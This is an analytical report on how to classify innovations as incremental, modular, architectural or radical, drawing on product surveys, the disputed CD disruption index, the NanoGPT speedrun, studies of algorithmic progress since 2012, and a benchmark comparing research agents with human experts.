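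Raters shouldn't know who made a change. The scientists in the survey by Bao and colleagues knew that AI had generated the hypotheses, so their views of the ideas can't be separated from their views of AI. For code, the organizers would need to remove names, dates, comments and commit messages, put all descriptions into one format, and shuffle the order. They should also hide the benchmark score, because a large gain may make an ordinary edit look deeper than it is. After rating the changes, raters could guess whether an agent or a person made each one. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. It will certainly fail for famous methods, since an expert will recognize Muon from its equations, so the organizers should use those methods as examples when training raters.

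Five raters would be a reasonable number, because they form ten pairs to compare, and one eccentric rater would stand out. They should work in the field, have no part in writing the rule, and practice on separate examples with known answers. Each would then label every change alone. The raters could discuss their labels afterward to produce a final one, as long as the organizers keep the originals. Language models from several developers could label the same changes, with their agreement reported separately.

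For each change, raters would answer the rule's two questions, about principles and linkages, and the organizers would derive the type from the answers. The separate answers would show which question raters disagree on. If two raters agree 90% of the time on each question and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on the type only 81% of the time. Novelty would need its own scale, perhaps the four thresholds of Du and colleagues. Raters should be able to answer "can't tell".

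With two raters, four equally common types and a true kappa of 0.6, a sample of 240 changes would measure kappa to within about 0.08. The 120 changes by agents alone would give a margin of about 0.11. More raters would narrow both margins somewhat. A plain random sample in which 2% of changes are novel and kappa is 0.39 would need about 3,800 changes for a margin of 0.1. At twenty minutes per change, 240 changes would take each rater 80 hours, which is a lot of work but feasible.

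The organizers should decide in advance how much agreement is enough, and they could use Krippendorff's cutoffs. If raters agree enough about new principles but not about linkages, evaluators could still report how many of an agent's changes introduce a new principle. They would have to stop separating modular changes from radical ones, and incremental changes from architectural ones, until someone writes a better rule for linkages.

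## How often people make each kind of innovation in industry and science

Comparing an agent's mix of changes with people's requires a base rate, which is the share of each type in a defined population of innovations. Researchers who study industry broadly agree that most innovations are small improvements, but they disagree about how common the other types are. In three well-known counts of new products, the share in the most novel category ranges from zero to 30%, largely because the researchers counted different things. For science, the most widely used measure is disputed.

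### New products

The industrial evidence is old and thin. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Product Innovations by Young and Small Firms* (2019) blames a lack of data for the fact that empirical work on new products lags far behind the theory. (The SBA is the US Small Business Administration.)

Keith Edwards and Theodore Gordon of the Futures Group, a consulting firm, made one of the largest counts. According to the summary in *Business Intellectual Property Protection*, it covered 8,074 innovations introduced on the US market in 1982, in 362 industries. They collected the innovations from announcements in trade journals and graded their significance. The economists Zoltan Acs and David Audretsch later analyzed the manufacturing innovations in their database. None of these had created an entirely new category of product. Just under 2% were the first of their type in an existing category, about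 13% were significant improvements, and about 85% were modest updates.

The zero is less surprising given that the graders had at most two years, before the study came out in 1984, to see whether a product would start a new category. Trade journals also announce many minor products.

Company managers gave different figures in a survey of about 700 companies, which the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reported in 1982. They classed 10% of their recent new products as new to the world and another 20% as new lines that took the company into a market where other firms already sold similar products. The rest were additions to existing lines, improvements, cheaper versions and old products aimed at new customers. Managers may judge their own products generously, and they are probably more likely to forget a small update than a new line.

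Elko Kleinschmidt and Robert Cooper (1991) studied 195 industrial products and classed 30% as highly innovative, 47% as moderately innovative and 23% as low in innovativeness. The highly innovative group combined products new to the world with innovative lines new to the company. But they asked firms for examples of both successes and failures, so the 30% may not hold for industry as a whole.

| Count | Population | Who supplied or graded the cases | Most novel category |
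|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 innovation database | Manufacturing innovations announced in trade journals | Outside researchers | Created a new product category: 0% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Companies' recent new products | Managers | New to the world: 10% |
| Kleinschmidt and Cooper | Chosen successes and failures | Managers and researchers | Highly innovative: 30% |

The European Union's Community Innovation Survey asks firms whether they have introduced a product new to their market or only new to the firm. Its headline figures are shares of firms, which readers can easily mistake for shares of innovations. A firm with one product new to its market and fifty minor updates counts as having a new-to-market product, although 98% of its innovations are minor.

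### Scoring papers by later citations

Papers and patents are easier to count because they list their references. The best-known measure based on these lists is the CD index, short for consolidation and disruption. If later authors cite a paper but not the work it built on, the paper counts as having displaced that work. If they cite both, the paper counts as having consolidated the earlier work.

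To calculate the index, a researcher picks a focal paper and a period, usually five years, and sorts the papers published in that period into three groups. N_F is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper. Then

CD = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose five later papers are relevant.

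| Later paper | Cites the focal paper | Cites any of its references |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | Yes |
| E | No | Yes |

Here N_F is 3, N_B is 1 and N_R is 1, so CD is (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. The index runs from −1, when every relevant paper cites both the focal paper and its references, to 1, when every one cites only the focal paper.

*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) illustrates the scale with two Nobel-winning papers, each cited more than a hundred times within five years. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA replaced earlier models and scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on a method for calculating the structure of electrons relied on established theorems, which later authors still cited, and scores −0.22.

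In a study published in *Nature* in 2023, they applied the index to about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and to more than 3 million patents. The average score fell in every field. In the social sciences it dropped from 0.52 to 0.04, and in the physical sciences from 0.36 to 0. However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed. Their share shrank because the total number of papers and patents grew.

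### The missing references

A mistake in a database can produce the maximum score. In the example above, if the database is missing the focal paper's reference list, paper D appears to cite only the focal paper and paper E is no longer relevant. N_F becomes 4, the other two counts become zero, and CD rises from 0.4 to 1.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that errors like this produced the decline. They found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the 2023 study's data. A bug in the plotting software had dropped these papers from the graphs of the score distribution, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

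They traced such scores using SciSciNet, an open database, because Web of Science, the main source for the 2023 study, isn't freely available. In SciSciNet, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 have no recorded references. The team opened 100 of these papers at random and found that 93 did contain references. Papers with no recorded references become rarer over time, so the average score would fall as record-keeping improved, even if scientists worked exactly as before.

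Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics used a much worse database. Papers with a score of 1 make up 23.1% of the SciSciNet sample but only 4.3% of the Web of Science sample. A fifth of the SciSciNet works that they could match to another database were not research, including editorials and obituaries, and a keyword search also found 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them.

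This largely answers the criticism based on checking papers by hand, but not the one based on the removal test, which the critics also ran on Web of Science data. The removal test has a weakness, because removing every paper with a score of 1 also removes any that deserved it. Some important papers do cite nothing, and Park and colleagues give Dennis Gabor's paper on his invention of holography as an example.

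A better test keeps all the papers and adjusts for missing reference lists. Park and colleagues ran such a test on their own data, using a statistical model that Holst and colleagues had proposed. Predicted disruption scores for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues call this a large decline because the average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper scores 0.131.

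Both sides seem to be partly right. The original averages fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so a decline of 0.082 is about a fifth of the drop in the 2023 graphs. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for changes in how much authors cite. Most of the original drop seems to disappear, but the remaining decline is statistically solid. The gap between average and Nobel-winning papers is small on a scale from −1 to 1, so it is an odd standard for calling a change large.

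*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on August 12, 2026. By then the critics had softened their wording. Their new title, as given in Vrije Universiteit Brussel's announcement, says that dataset artefacts "can partially drive the measured decline", though the announcement also says almost the entire decline disappears. INSEAD, where Park works, announced that the team had refuted the criticism. In *Disruption eruption*, an outside commentary, Curry and Waltman (2026) wrote that the exchange had not settled the debate, and in late October, in *Meta Morsels 3*, Curry (2026) still described it as not fully resolved.

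### Longer reference lists

The index would have another problem even if every record were perfect. Suppose the focal paper in the example had also cited a popular statistics manual, which 15 other papers cited in the same period without citing the focal paper. N_R would rise from 1 to 16, and CD would fall from 0.4 to 2/20, or 0.1, although the focal paper's idea and influence would be the same.

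Authors now cite more than they used to, which should push scores toward zero. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) describes Huang and Xie's argument that large teams appear less disruptive for the same reason, because they cite more references. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that when Alexander Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the growth in citations, they found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. The 2023 study had still found a decline after several adjustments of this kind.

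Evidence that doesn't use citations is therefore especially valuable. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Three of its five authors also wrote the 2023 paper, and the team found the studies mainly by searching for works that cite four articles about the index. Many of the studies use some version of the same formula, so they may share its faults. But one, by Bowen and colleagues, compared the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others looked at cars and mobile phones and found that early models were the most disruptive. That may partly be another edge effect, because the first models in a dataset have few earlier ones to resemble. The list also includes exceptions, such as a rise in disruptiveness in fetal surgery.

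Even without these problems, the index wouldn't show what share of innovations are radical. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers in which the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. But a score just above zero means only that slightly more later papers cited the paper without its references than cited it with them, which isn't enough to call it radical. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that citation is a complex social practice, which a formula can't simply convert into a measure of disruption. Russell Funk, who helped develop the index, told the science writer Nicola Jones that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

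### Unusual combinations of earlier work

The other common approach looks at what a paper draws on instead of what happens to it later. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues applied it to 17.9 million papers. They paired every reference in each paper with every other, so a paper with 20 references has 190 pairs. They then replaced each reference with its journal and counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all the papers of that year.

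Some pairs are common just because the journals are large. To allow for this, the team shuffled the citations at random, while keeping the number that each paper made and received and how those citations were spread over time. Repeating the shuffle shows how often each pair would turn up by chance. The score for a pair is

z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

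If a pair of journals occurs 130 times, and the shuffled data give an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the pair's z-score is 3. A negative z-score means the pair occurs less often than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi and colleagues reduced each paper's list of scores to two numbers, the median for its typical combination and the 10th percentile for its more unusual ones. How common unusual combinations appear to be depends on which number is used. Only 2.67% of papers from the 1990s had a median below zero, meaning that at least half their pairs were rarer than expected by chance. But 40.7% had a 10th percentile below zero, which requires only about a tenth of a paper's pairs to be that rare.

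Conventional papers with some unusual pairs were the most likely to be hits, which Uzzi and colleagues defined as the 5% of papers most cited over eight years. Of the papers with a high median and a negative 10th percentile, 9.11% were hits, compared with 5.82% of papers that were only conventional, 5.33% of papers that had unusual pairs without the conventional core, and 2.05% of papers with neither feature.

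An unusual pair of journals in a paper's reference list doesn't show that the paper contains a new principle. An author can apply a routine method from one field to a routine problem in another, or present an entirely new idea with a conventional list of references. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) contrast the unusualness of journal pairs with disruption, which concerns whether a paper eclipses the work it builds on. A paper can score high on either measure and low on the other.

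### Attempts, launches and successes

Much of the disagreement among these figures comes from choices made before grading, and the choice of population is the easiest to overlook. In Kleinschmidt and Cooper's sample, 78% of the highly innovative products succeeded, compared with 51% of the moderately innovative and 68% of the least innovative. Highly innovative products were 30% of the sample, but these rates imply that they were about 37% of the successes and 18% of the failures. Someone who studied only successes would therefore find about twice as large a share of highly innovative products as someone who studied only failures.

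All of those products had reached the market, but many projects never do. Suppose a company starts 100 projects, 20 of them radical, and launches a quarter of the radical ones and three-quarters of the others. It would launch 5 radical products and 60 others, so radical projects would make up 20% of its attempts but less than 8% of its launches. We don't have the actual cancellation rates, but companies probably abandon unfamiliar projects more often.

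This matters for any comparison with AI research agents, because an agent's log can record every attempt. In a two-day run, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. The entries in an industrial database are more like those 20 than the full 700. Comparing all 700 with a list of launched products would probably be unfair to one side, though it isn't obvious which.

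The share can change just as much depending on whom a product must be new to. In the Booz Allen Hamilton survey, 10% of products were new to the world, and 30% were new to the world or a new line for the company. Counting products that were new to the market would usually give a share between those two.

How soon innovations are judged affects some kinds more than others. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that innovations based on a new technological principle develop slowly because their makers face many unsolved problems. Innovations that rearrange existing principles can spread quickly, especially if the components already work well elsewhere. An early count based on impact would therefore miss more of the first kind than of the second. The CD index has a similar problem. However new its idea is, a paper that nobody cites within the chosen period scores zero if later papers cite its references,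 and has no score if they don't. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) limits the calculation to papers with at least one reference and one later citation, which avoids false perfect scores but excludes every paper with no later citations.

Some methods fix in advance the share of papers that count as creative. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than other papers to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as novelty combined with impact. A ranking like this can compare two groups, but about a tenth of all papers will always be in the top tenth, however few contain new ideas.

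### Architectural innovations

None of the product counts above has a separate category for architectural innovations. Henderson and Clark's portable fan, made by a company that had sold only ceiling fans, might count as a significant improvement in the 1982 database and as a new product line in the Booz Allen Hamilton survey. Neither label would show that the company had rearranged familiar parts.

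The citation measures don't fill the gap. Uzzi and colleagues' method identifies unusual combinations by detecting when a paper cites two distant journals. That doesn't show that anyone has connected two components in a new way, as architectural innovation requires. Ding and colleagues come a little closer by separating new combinations of existing knowledge from the introduction of new phrases, but they are still distinguishing kinds of novelty in a text.

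Verhoeven and colleagues treat radical and architectural novelty as separate types, but they don't count how often each occurs. Lee and Veloso's patent study covers one field and uses only two categories, so it can't supply shares for all four types. A team could make a wider count by drawing a random sample of old product announcements, finding each product's predecessor, and checking whether the core concepts or the linkages between components had changed. The announcements may not contain enough detail to identify changes in linkages, since a trade journal is more likely to mention a stronger motor than a new relationship between the motor and the blade.

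## Kinds of innovation in AI research done by people

Old product announcements rarely show how a product's parts fit together. The NanoGPT speedrun is better documented, because contestants publish the code for each record and anyone can compare it with the previous record's code. Most of the speedup comes from modest changes, many of them borrowed from published work. In a study that goes back to 2012, two large changes account for most of the improvement. The findings are compatible, because the contest began with a transformer and has kept to small models.

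### Twenty-two months of records

The contest started in May 2024 from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes to reach the target loss of 3.28. Contestants may change almost anything except the training and test text, and they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had submitted 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The first record is the baseline, so the other 76 are improvements. An AI agent and a person share credit for four of these, and people made the rest.

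These people are not a sample of professional researchers. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by a contestant who had studied language models for six months, outside a job unrelated to AI. The contestant devised most of the improvements it describes and calls them "pretty surface level". The archive also leaves out failures, which seem to be common, since the same contestant's advice for having a good idea is to "first have 20 bad ideas".

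### METR's two scales

In April 2026 METR published a classification of all 77 records by depth (how non-obvious the idea is) and provenance (where it came from).

| Scale | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shallow | Trivial use of a library, tuning of settings and similar changes | Upgrading PyTorch |
| Depth | Moderate | Non-trivial adaptation that requires expertise in the field | Changing the batch size in three phases |
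| Depth | Deep | Novel idea, or a non-obvious application from another field | Bigram hash embedding |
| Depth | Breakthrough | New research contribution that others adopt widely | Muon |
| Provenance | Imported | Technique taken directly from a paper or library | FlashAttention 3 |
| Provenance | Adapted | Existing work with significant modification | U-Net skip connections |
| Provenance | Invented | Core idea originated in the speedrun | Paired-head attention |

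One METR researcher assigned the labels with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR reports no test of whether a second rater would choose the same labels, and in some cases a second rater probably wouldn't. For example, bigram hash embedding gives the model extra learned information about each pair of neighboring tokens. METR labels it invented but also describes it as combining a 2017 idea with ideas from Engram, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so another rater could reasonably label it adapted.

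Records that combine several changes are hard to classify here too. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) asked Claude to sort the speedrun's records by area, such as network design or optimizer, and to choose the most representative area for each combined record. Gundlach spot-checked the results and found them fair, but calls the sorting "inherently subjective". Changes to the network's design contributed the most in this count.

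Neither of METR's scales measures whether a component's principle or a linkage changed, so the classification doesn't show how many of the records are modular or architectural.

### How much the modest changes contributed

METR found that shallow and moderate records together drove about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. This sounds like two-thirds, but speedups multiply. If these records made the program 21 times faster, the deep and breakthrough records had to supply only another 31/21, or about 1.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, the shallow and moderate share is

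ln 21 / ln 31 ≈ 0.89

METR doesn't spell out its method, but its provenance figures fit this reading. It credits imported ideas with a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas with 3.0-fold and invented ideas with 1.6-fold. These multiply to about 32, which matches 31 allowing for rounding, but add up to only 11.

The logarithmic scale also gives equal credit for equal proportional speedups, whether they come early or late. The second record cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4, and the twelfth cut it from 7.2 to 5.03. Each made the program 1.43 times faster, so each gets about 10% of the credit. Counting minutes saved would give the second record about six times as much credit as the twelfth.

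Even among modest changes, the gains are uneven. According to the times in Jordan's log, four of the 76 improvements accounted for 40% of the total gain. One tuned the learning rate and added rotary embeddings. Two others each combined several changes, including ReLU² and QK-norm in one and several new skip connections in the other. The fourth, the twelfth record, adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for programming different patterns of attention.

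METR uses the twelfth record to show how much relatively shallow contributions can achieve. The tool is sophisticated, but the contestant essentially just switched to it, so "shallow" describes the contestant's step and not the idea behind it. On the logarithmic scale, imported ideas supplied about 55% of the speedup and adapted ideas another 32%. The 89% shows how far a contest can get by using existing ideas, not that those ideas were incremental when somebody first had them.

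### Inventions came late

Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with 33% of the later records. So about 20 of the 76 improvements, or roughly a quarter, were inventions.

The inventions made up a quarter of the improvements and brought a combined gain of 1.6-fold. Muon alone accounts for 1.26-fold, which leaves about 1.27-fold for the other 19 or so, a little over 1% each. Every kind of change was bringing small gains by then. The records after the twenty-first cut the time from about 3 minutes to 1.43, an average speedup of 1.3% per record. Inventions made up about a third of these later records and supplied about a third of the later gain. The estimate is rough because METR's 1.6 is a rounded figure, but it gives no sign that inventions produced smaller gains than borrowed ideas at the same stage.

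The early contestants had years of published techniques to borrow. Once they had used the best of these, a larger share of the remaining improvements had to be new. The rate of human invention therefore rose from one in twenty to one in three within a single contest. METR suggests starting agents from a chosen record and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point. Comparisons of how often agents and people invent something also need a shared starting point.

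How much a late change helped also depended little on how much thought went into it. One of the 2025 changes, the Smear Module, lets each token take in a little of the one before it. Attention layers often look back a single position, and the module does the same job with less computation. It saved about 1.5 seconds. Changing the number of certain adjustable weights from 64 to 56 or 72 saved about as much, for reasons the contestant didn't fully understand.

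### Who gets credit for later gains

Some records with modest gains would have been useless without Muon. The fourth record improved Muon itself and made training 1.12 times faster. The sixth divided Muon's extra calculations among the eight processors and made training a further 1.16 times faster. Several of the 2025 changes also depend on Muon, including a more accurate way to even out its matrix and a faster way to multiply a matrix by its own transpose.

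In a chronological count, Muon gets credit only for its first gain, a factor of 1.26, which is about 7% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Adding the fourth and sixth records raises Muon's factor to 1.63 and its share to 14%.

But giving Muon all the credit for the sixth record seems wrong too, because somebody had to work out how to divide the calculations. The table shows three ways to split the credit for Muon and the sixth record, assuming that the sixth record's factor would have been the same right after Muon and that the record would have gained nothing without Muon.

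| Method | Muon | Dividing the calculations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Loss from removing each one | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.70 |
| Average over both orders | 1.36 | 1.08 | 1.46 |

The second method counts the shared gain twice, so the product is too large. The third, which game theorists call the Shapley value, avoids this by averaging what each change adds when it comes first and when it comes second. It is probably the fairest of the three, but it requires testing every combination of changes, which is infeasible with 76 improvements.

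METR's finding holds even if some later gains depended on Muon. If METR graded the fourth and sixth records as shallow or moderate, crediting both entirely to Muon would raise the deep and breakthrough share of the speedup from 11% to about 19%. More modest ideas would still account for about four-fifths of it.

### The transformer's share of progress since 2012

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used their own experiments to study a longer period. They measured how much computation a new method saves. If an old method needs computation C to reach some loss, and a new method needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss, then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. The gain is a function of C so that it can differ between small and large models.

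They first took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older version. Most of the gains were small. A newer formula in the feedforward layer gave a 1.17-fold gain and rotary embeddings gave 1.44-fold, while the choice among three common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. The largest gain from a change to the transformer's design, 1.87-fold, came from normalizing values before each layer instead of after it.

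Then they undid four improvements at once. The separate efficiency gains multiplied to 3.55-fold, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the version without the four improvements. For everything they tested, starting from an LSTM (the standard recurrent network before the transformer), the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. This is the same double counting as in the second row of the table above.

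A 7.9-fold gain is tiny next to an influential 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who concluded from published results that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how fast the rest shrinks as computation grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. With these exponents, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows roughly as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. Undoing the four improvements hardly changed the transformer's exponent, which suggests that their gains stay about the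 same at any scale.

The other large change was in how developers divide computation between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that the text should grow at least as fast as the model. The difference between the two rules grows as computation increases.

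Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, the gains are as follows.

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

(In their abstract, Gundlach and colleagues give a total of 6,930, which comes from an earlier version.)

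Two changes therefore account for 88% of the total. Under the five-step rule, replacing the LSTM's layers with a transformer's is a radical innovation, but Chinchilla's rule is incremental because it changes the values of two existing settings and no components or linkages.

### Doubts about the long-run figures

The 352-fold gain is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues apply the result. In their own sensitivity test, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger and the curve still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 arithmetic operations. They also had far less published advice on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better tuning might have helped the LSTM more.

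The conclusion that the transformer and Chinchilla's rule account for most of the gain seems more reliable than the estimate of the total, because it holds in all these variations. The total falls short of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, but even if small improvements accounted for that entire factor, the two large changes would still account for about 70% of the gain.

The share of credit given to large changes could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues count the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, as a constant twofold gain within the 2.6. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* questions this, citing later research that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, growing with scale. If the gain is set to 7-fold and the design is counted as a third large change, the remaining small changes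 get only about 3% of the credit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the better recipes for these models appeared after 2023.

Gains that grow with scale also make it hard to tell when progress was made. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts models and invented nothing further, the models' efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, it wouldn't grow at all, using the estimate of a constant twofold gain. Part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be the growing value of the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

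### Better training data

Both histories omit most of the work on data. The speedrun's rules exclude it. In early 2025 one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, using a different way of dividing text into tokens. Jordan listed the run as interesting but did not count it as a record, because the rules require the tokens to stay the same.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much this omission might matter. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative published training recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency, and better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain.

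They describe the two sources as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains overlap in computation saved. Recipe and data together improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying their separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold.

Much of the progress in data came from gathering more of the internet and filtering it better. By 2025 some filters used a trained classifier to predict which text would improve a model. This is arguably a new principle for that component, which would make it a modular innovation. Nobody seems to have sorted the data improvements by type, so it's unclear whether including them would raise or lower the share of innovations that count as incremental. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have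 the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

### What each history leaves out

The speedrun probably overstates the share of AI research that is incremental. It started from a transformer, so its records can't include the transformer's invention, and because its target is small and fixed, it misses gains that appear only at scale. Gundlach found no record that clearly becomes much more valuable as models grow. A rival to the transformer would also have to beat a program that contestants have tuned for almost two years.

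The starting point also affects the apparent pace. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is more than sixfold a year, but Gundlach spreads the gains over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. In effect, the early contestants spent a few months applying several years of other people's research to an old model.

Some of the contest's ideas work on larger models. In October 2024, when the small model trained about 3.5 times faster than at the start, Jordan scaled the program up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Jordan expects some of the other tricks to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

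Small experiments can also produce large innovations. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI article, argues that the largest advances needed a great deal of computation to develop. A commenter objects that the three largest advances the article identifies all began at tiny scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers clearly outperform LSTMs even in very small models. But they warn that some methods might perform worse than existing ones until developers scale them up, and a contest like the speedrun would reject those methods.

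A history of landmarks has the opposite bias, because it compares a few named designs and can easily miss small improvements that nobody published or that many people made separately. The old-style transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested was old in only four respects. It kept a modern optimizer and modern starting values, so some of the improvement credited to the transformer may come from later refinements.

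Measuring progress by computation saved also leaves out work that makes large training runs possible. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations as Gundlach and colleagues count them, and some changes to normalization mainly keep training from breaking down. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of model research in the period they studied. In the speedrun, several small improvements were useful only because Muon existed. Conversely, developers could get the transformer's 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023 only after many smaller improvements had let them train models that large.

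## Kinds of change that research agents make on graded tasks

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had almost two years and a public archive, so their mix of changes is a poor standard for judging an agent that works for a few days. Jaffe and Sherburn published a fairer comparison in October 2026. They gave experts and language models the same eight research tasks and the same computing budget, then had another model classify each submission. It classified no submission from either group as an invention. The experts and the stronger model runs mostly combined methods that other people had published.

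### Experts and models on the same tasks

In the benchmark, TasteVal, the person or model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened, without knowing whether a person or a model asked. A attempt ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI research, or when 120 hours have passed. The tasks include choosing training text, training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions don't end up in future models' training data.

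Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford attempted the tasks, with at least two experts per task. They couldn't use AI to design experiments. They competed against 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, each of which attempted every task six times.

The classification has four classes. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Class | Definition | Example |
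|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows a published recipe, a library default or an obvious standard approach | A search for the best learning rate |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way, using each essentially as published | One paper's text filter with another's training schedule |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | A published filter rebuilt to score paragraphs in pairs |
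| Invented | Contains at least one structural component that isn't in the literature | A filter that works on an unpublished principle |

Jaffe and Sherburn chose 30 submissions from each of 18 models, drawing equally on each model's worst, middling and best runs. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which almost never marked a submission as their final choice. Claude Fable 5.0 labeled the 540 submissions, with web access and up to 100 turns per submission to search the literature. It labeled none of them Invented. It also found no inventions among about 1,600 further experiments from the top tenth of runs, including experiments that had failed and proposals that were never run.

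The experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, or roughly 5, 18 and 2 submissions. None of these two dozen experienced researchers produced an Invented submission, so the models' zero in that category does not by itself prove that they lack some human ability.

The setup probably made the experts less likely to invent new methods. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a literature review, which is good preparation for combining published methods. The experts then had 40 hours of computing to raise a score, so trying an untested idea was risky. Inventions were much more common among the later speedrun records, but METR used a looser scale for those records, and the contestants could fail as often as they liked.

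### More combining in the stronger runs

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the classes with each run's compute multiplier, which measures how efficiently the run used its computing time. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

Among runs with a multiplier below 0.5, most submissions were Tuned. In every bracket from 0.5 upward, most were Composed, and the Composed and Modified shares both tended to rise with the multiplier. The pattern by model is similar. Older models such as o1 typically found one valid submission and then used the rest of the budget to adjust its settings. No model released before GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one Modified submission among its 30, compared with the two or three expected at the experts' rate.

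Weak models might both tune more and score worse for some other reason, such as misreading results, so combining methods may not be what makes a run efficient. Some tasks might also reward careful tuning and little else. Comparing Tuned and Composed submissions by the same model on the same task would help separate these explanations.

The label also doesn't show whether each part of a combination helped. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model that keeps every change that seems to help could end up with a Composed submission in which half the components do nothing.

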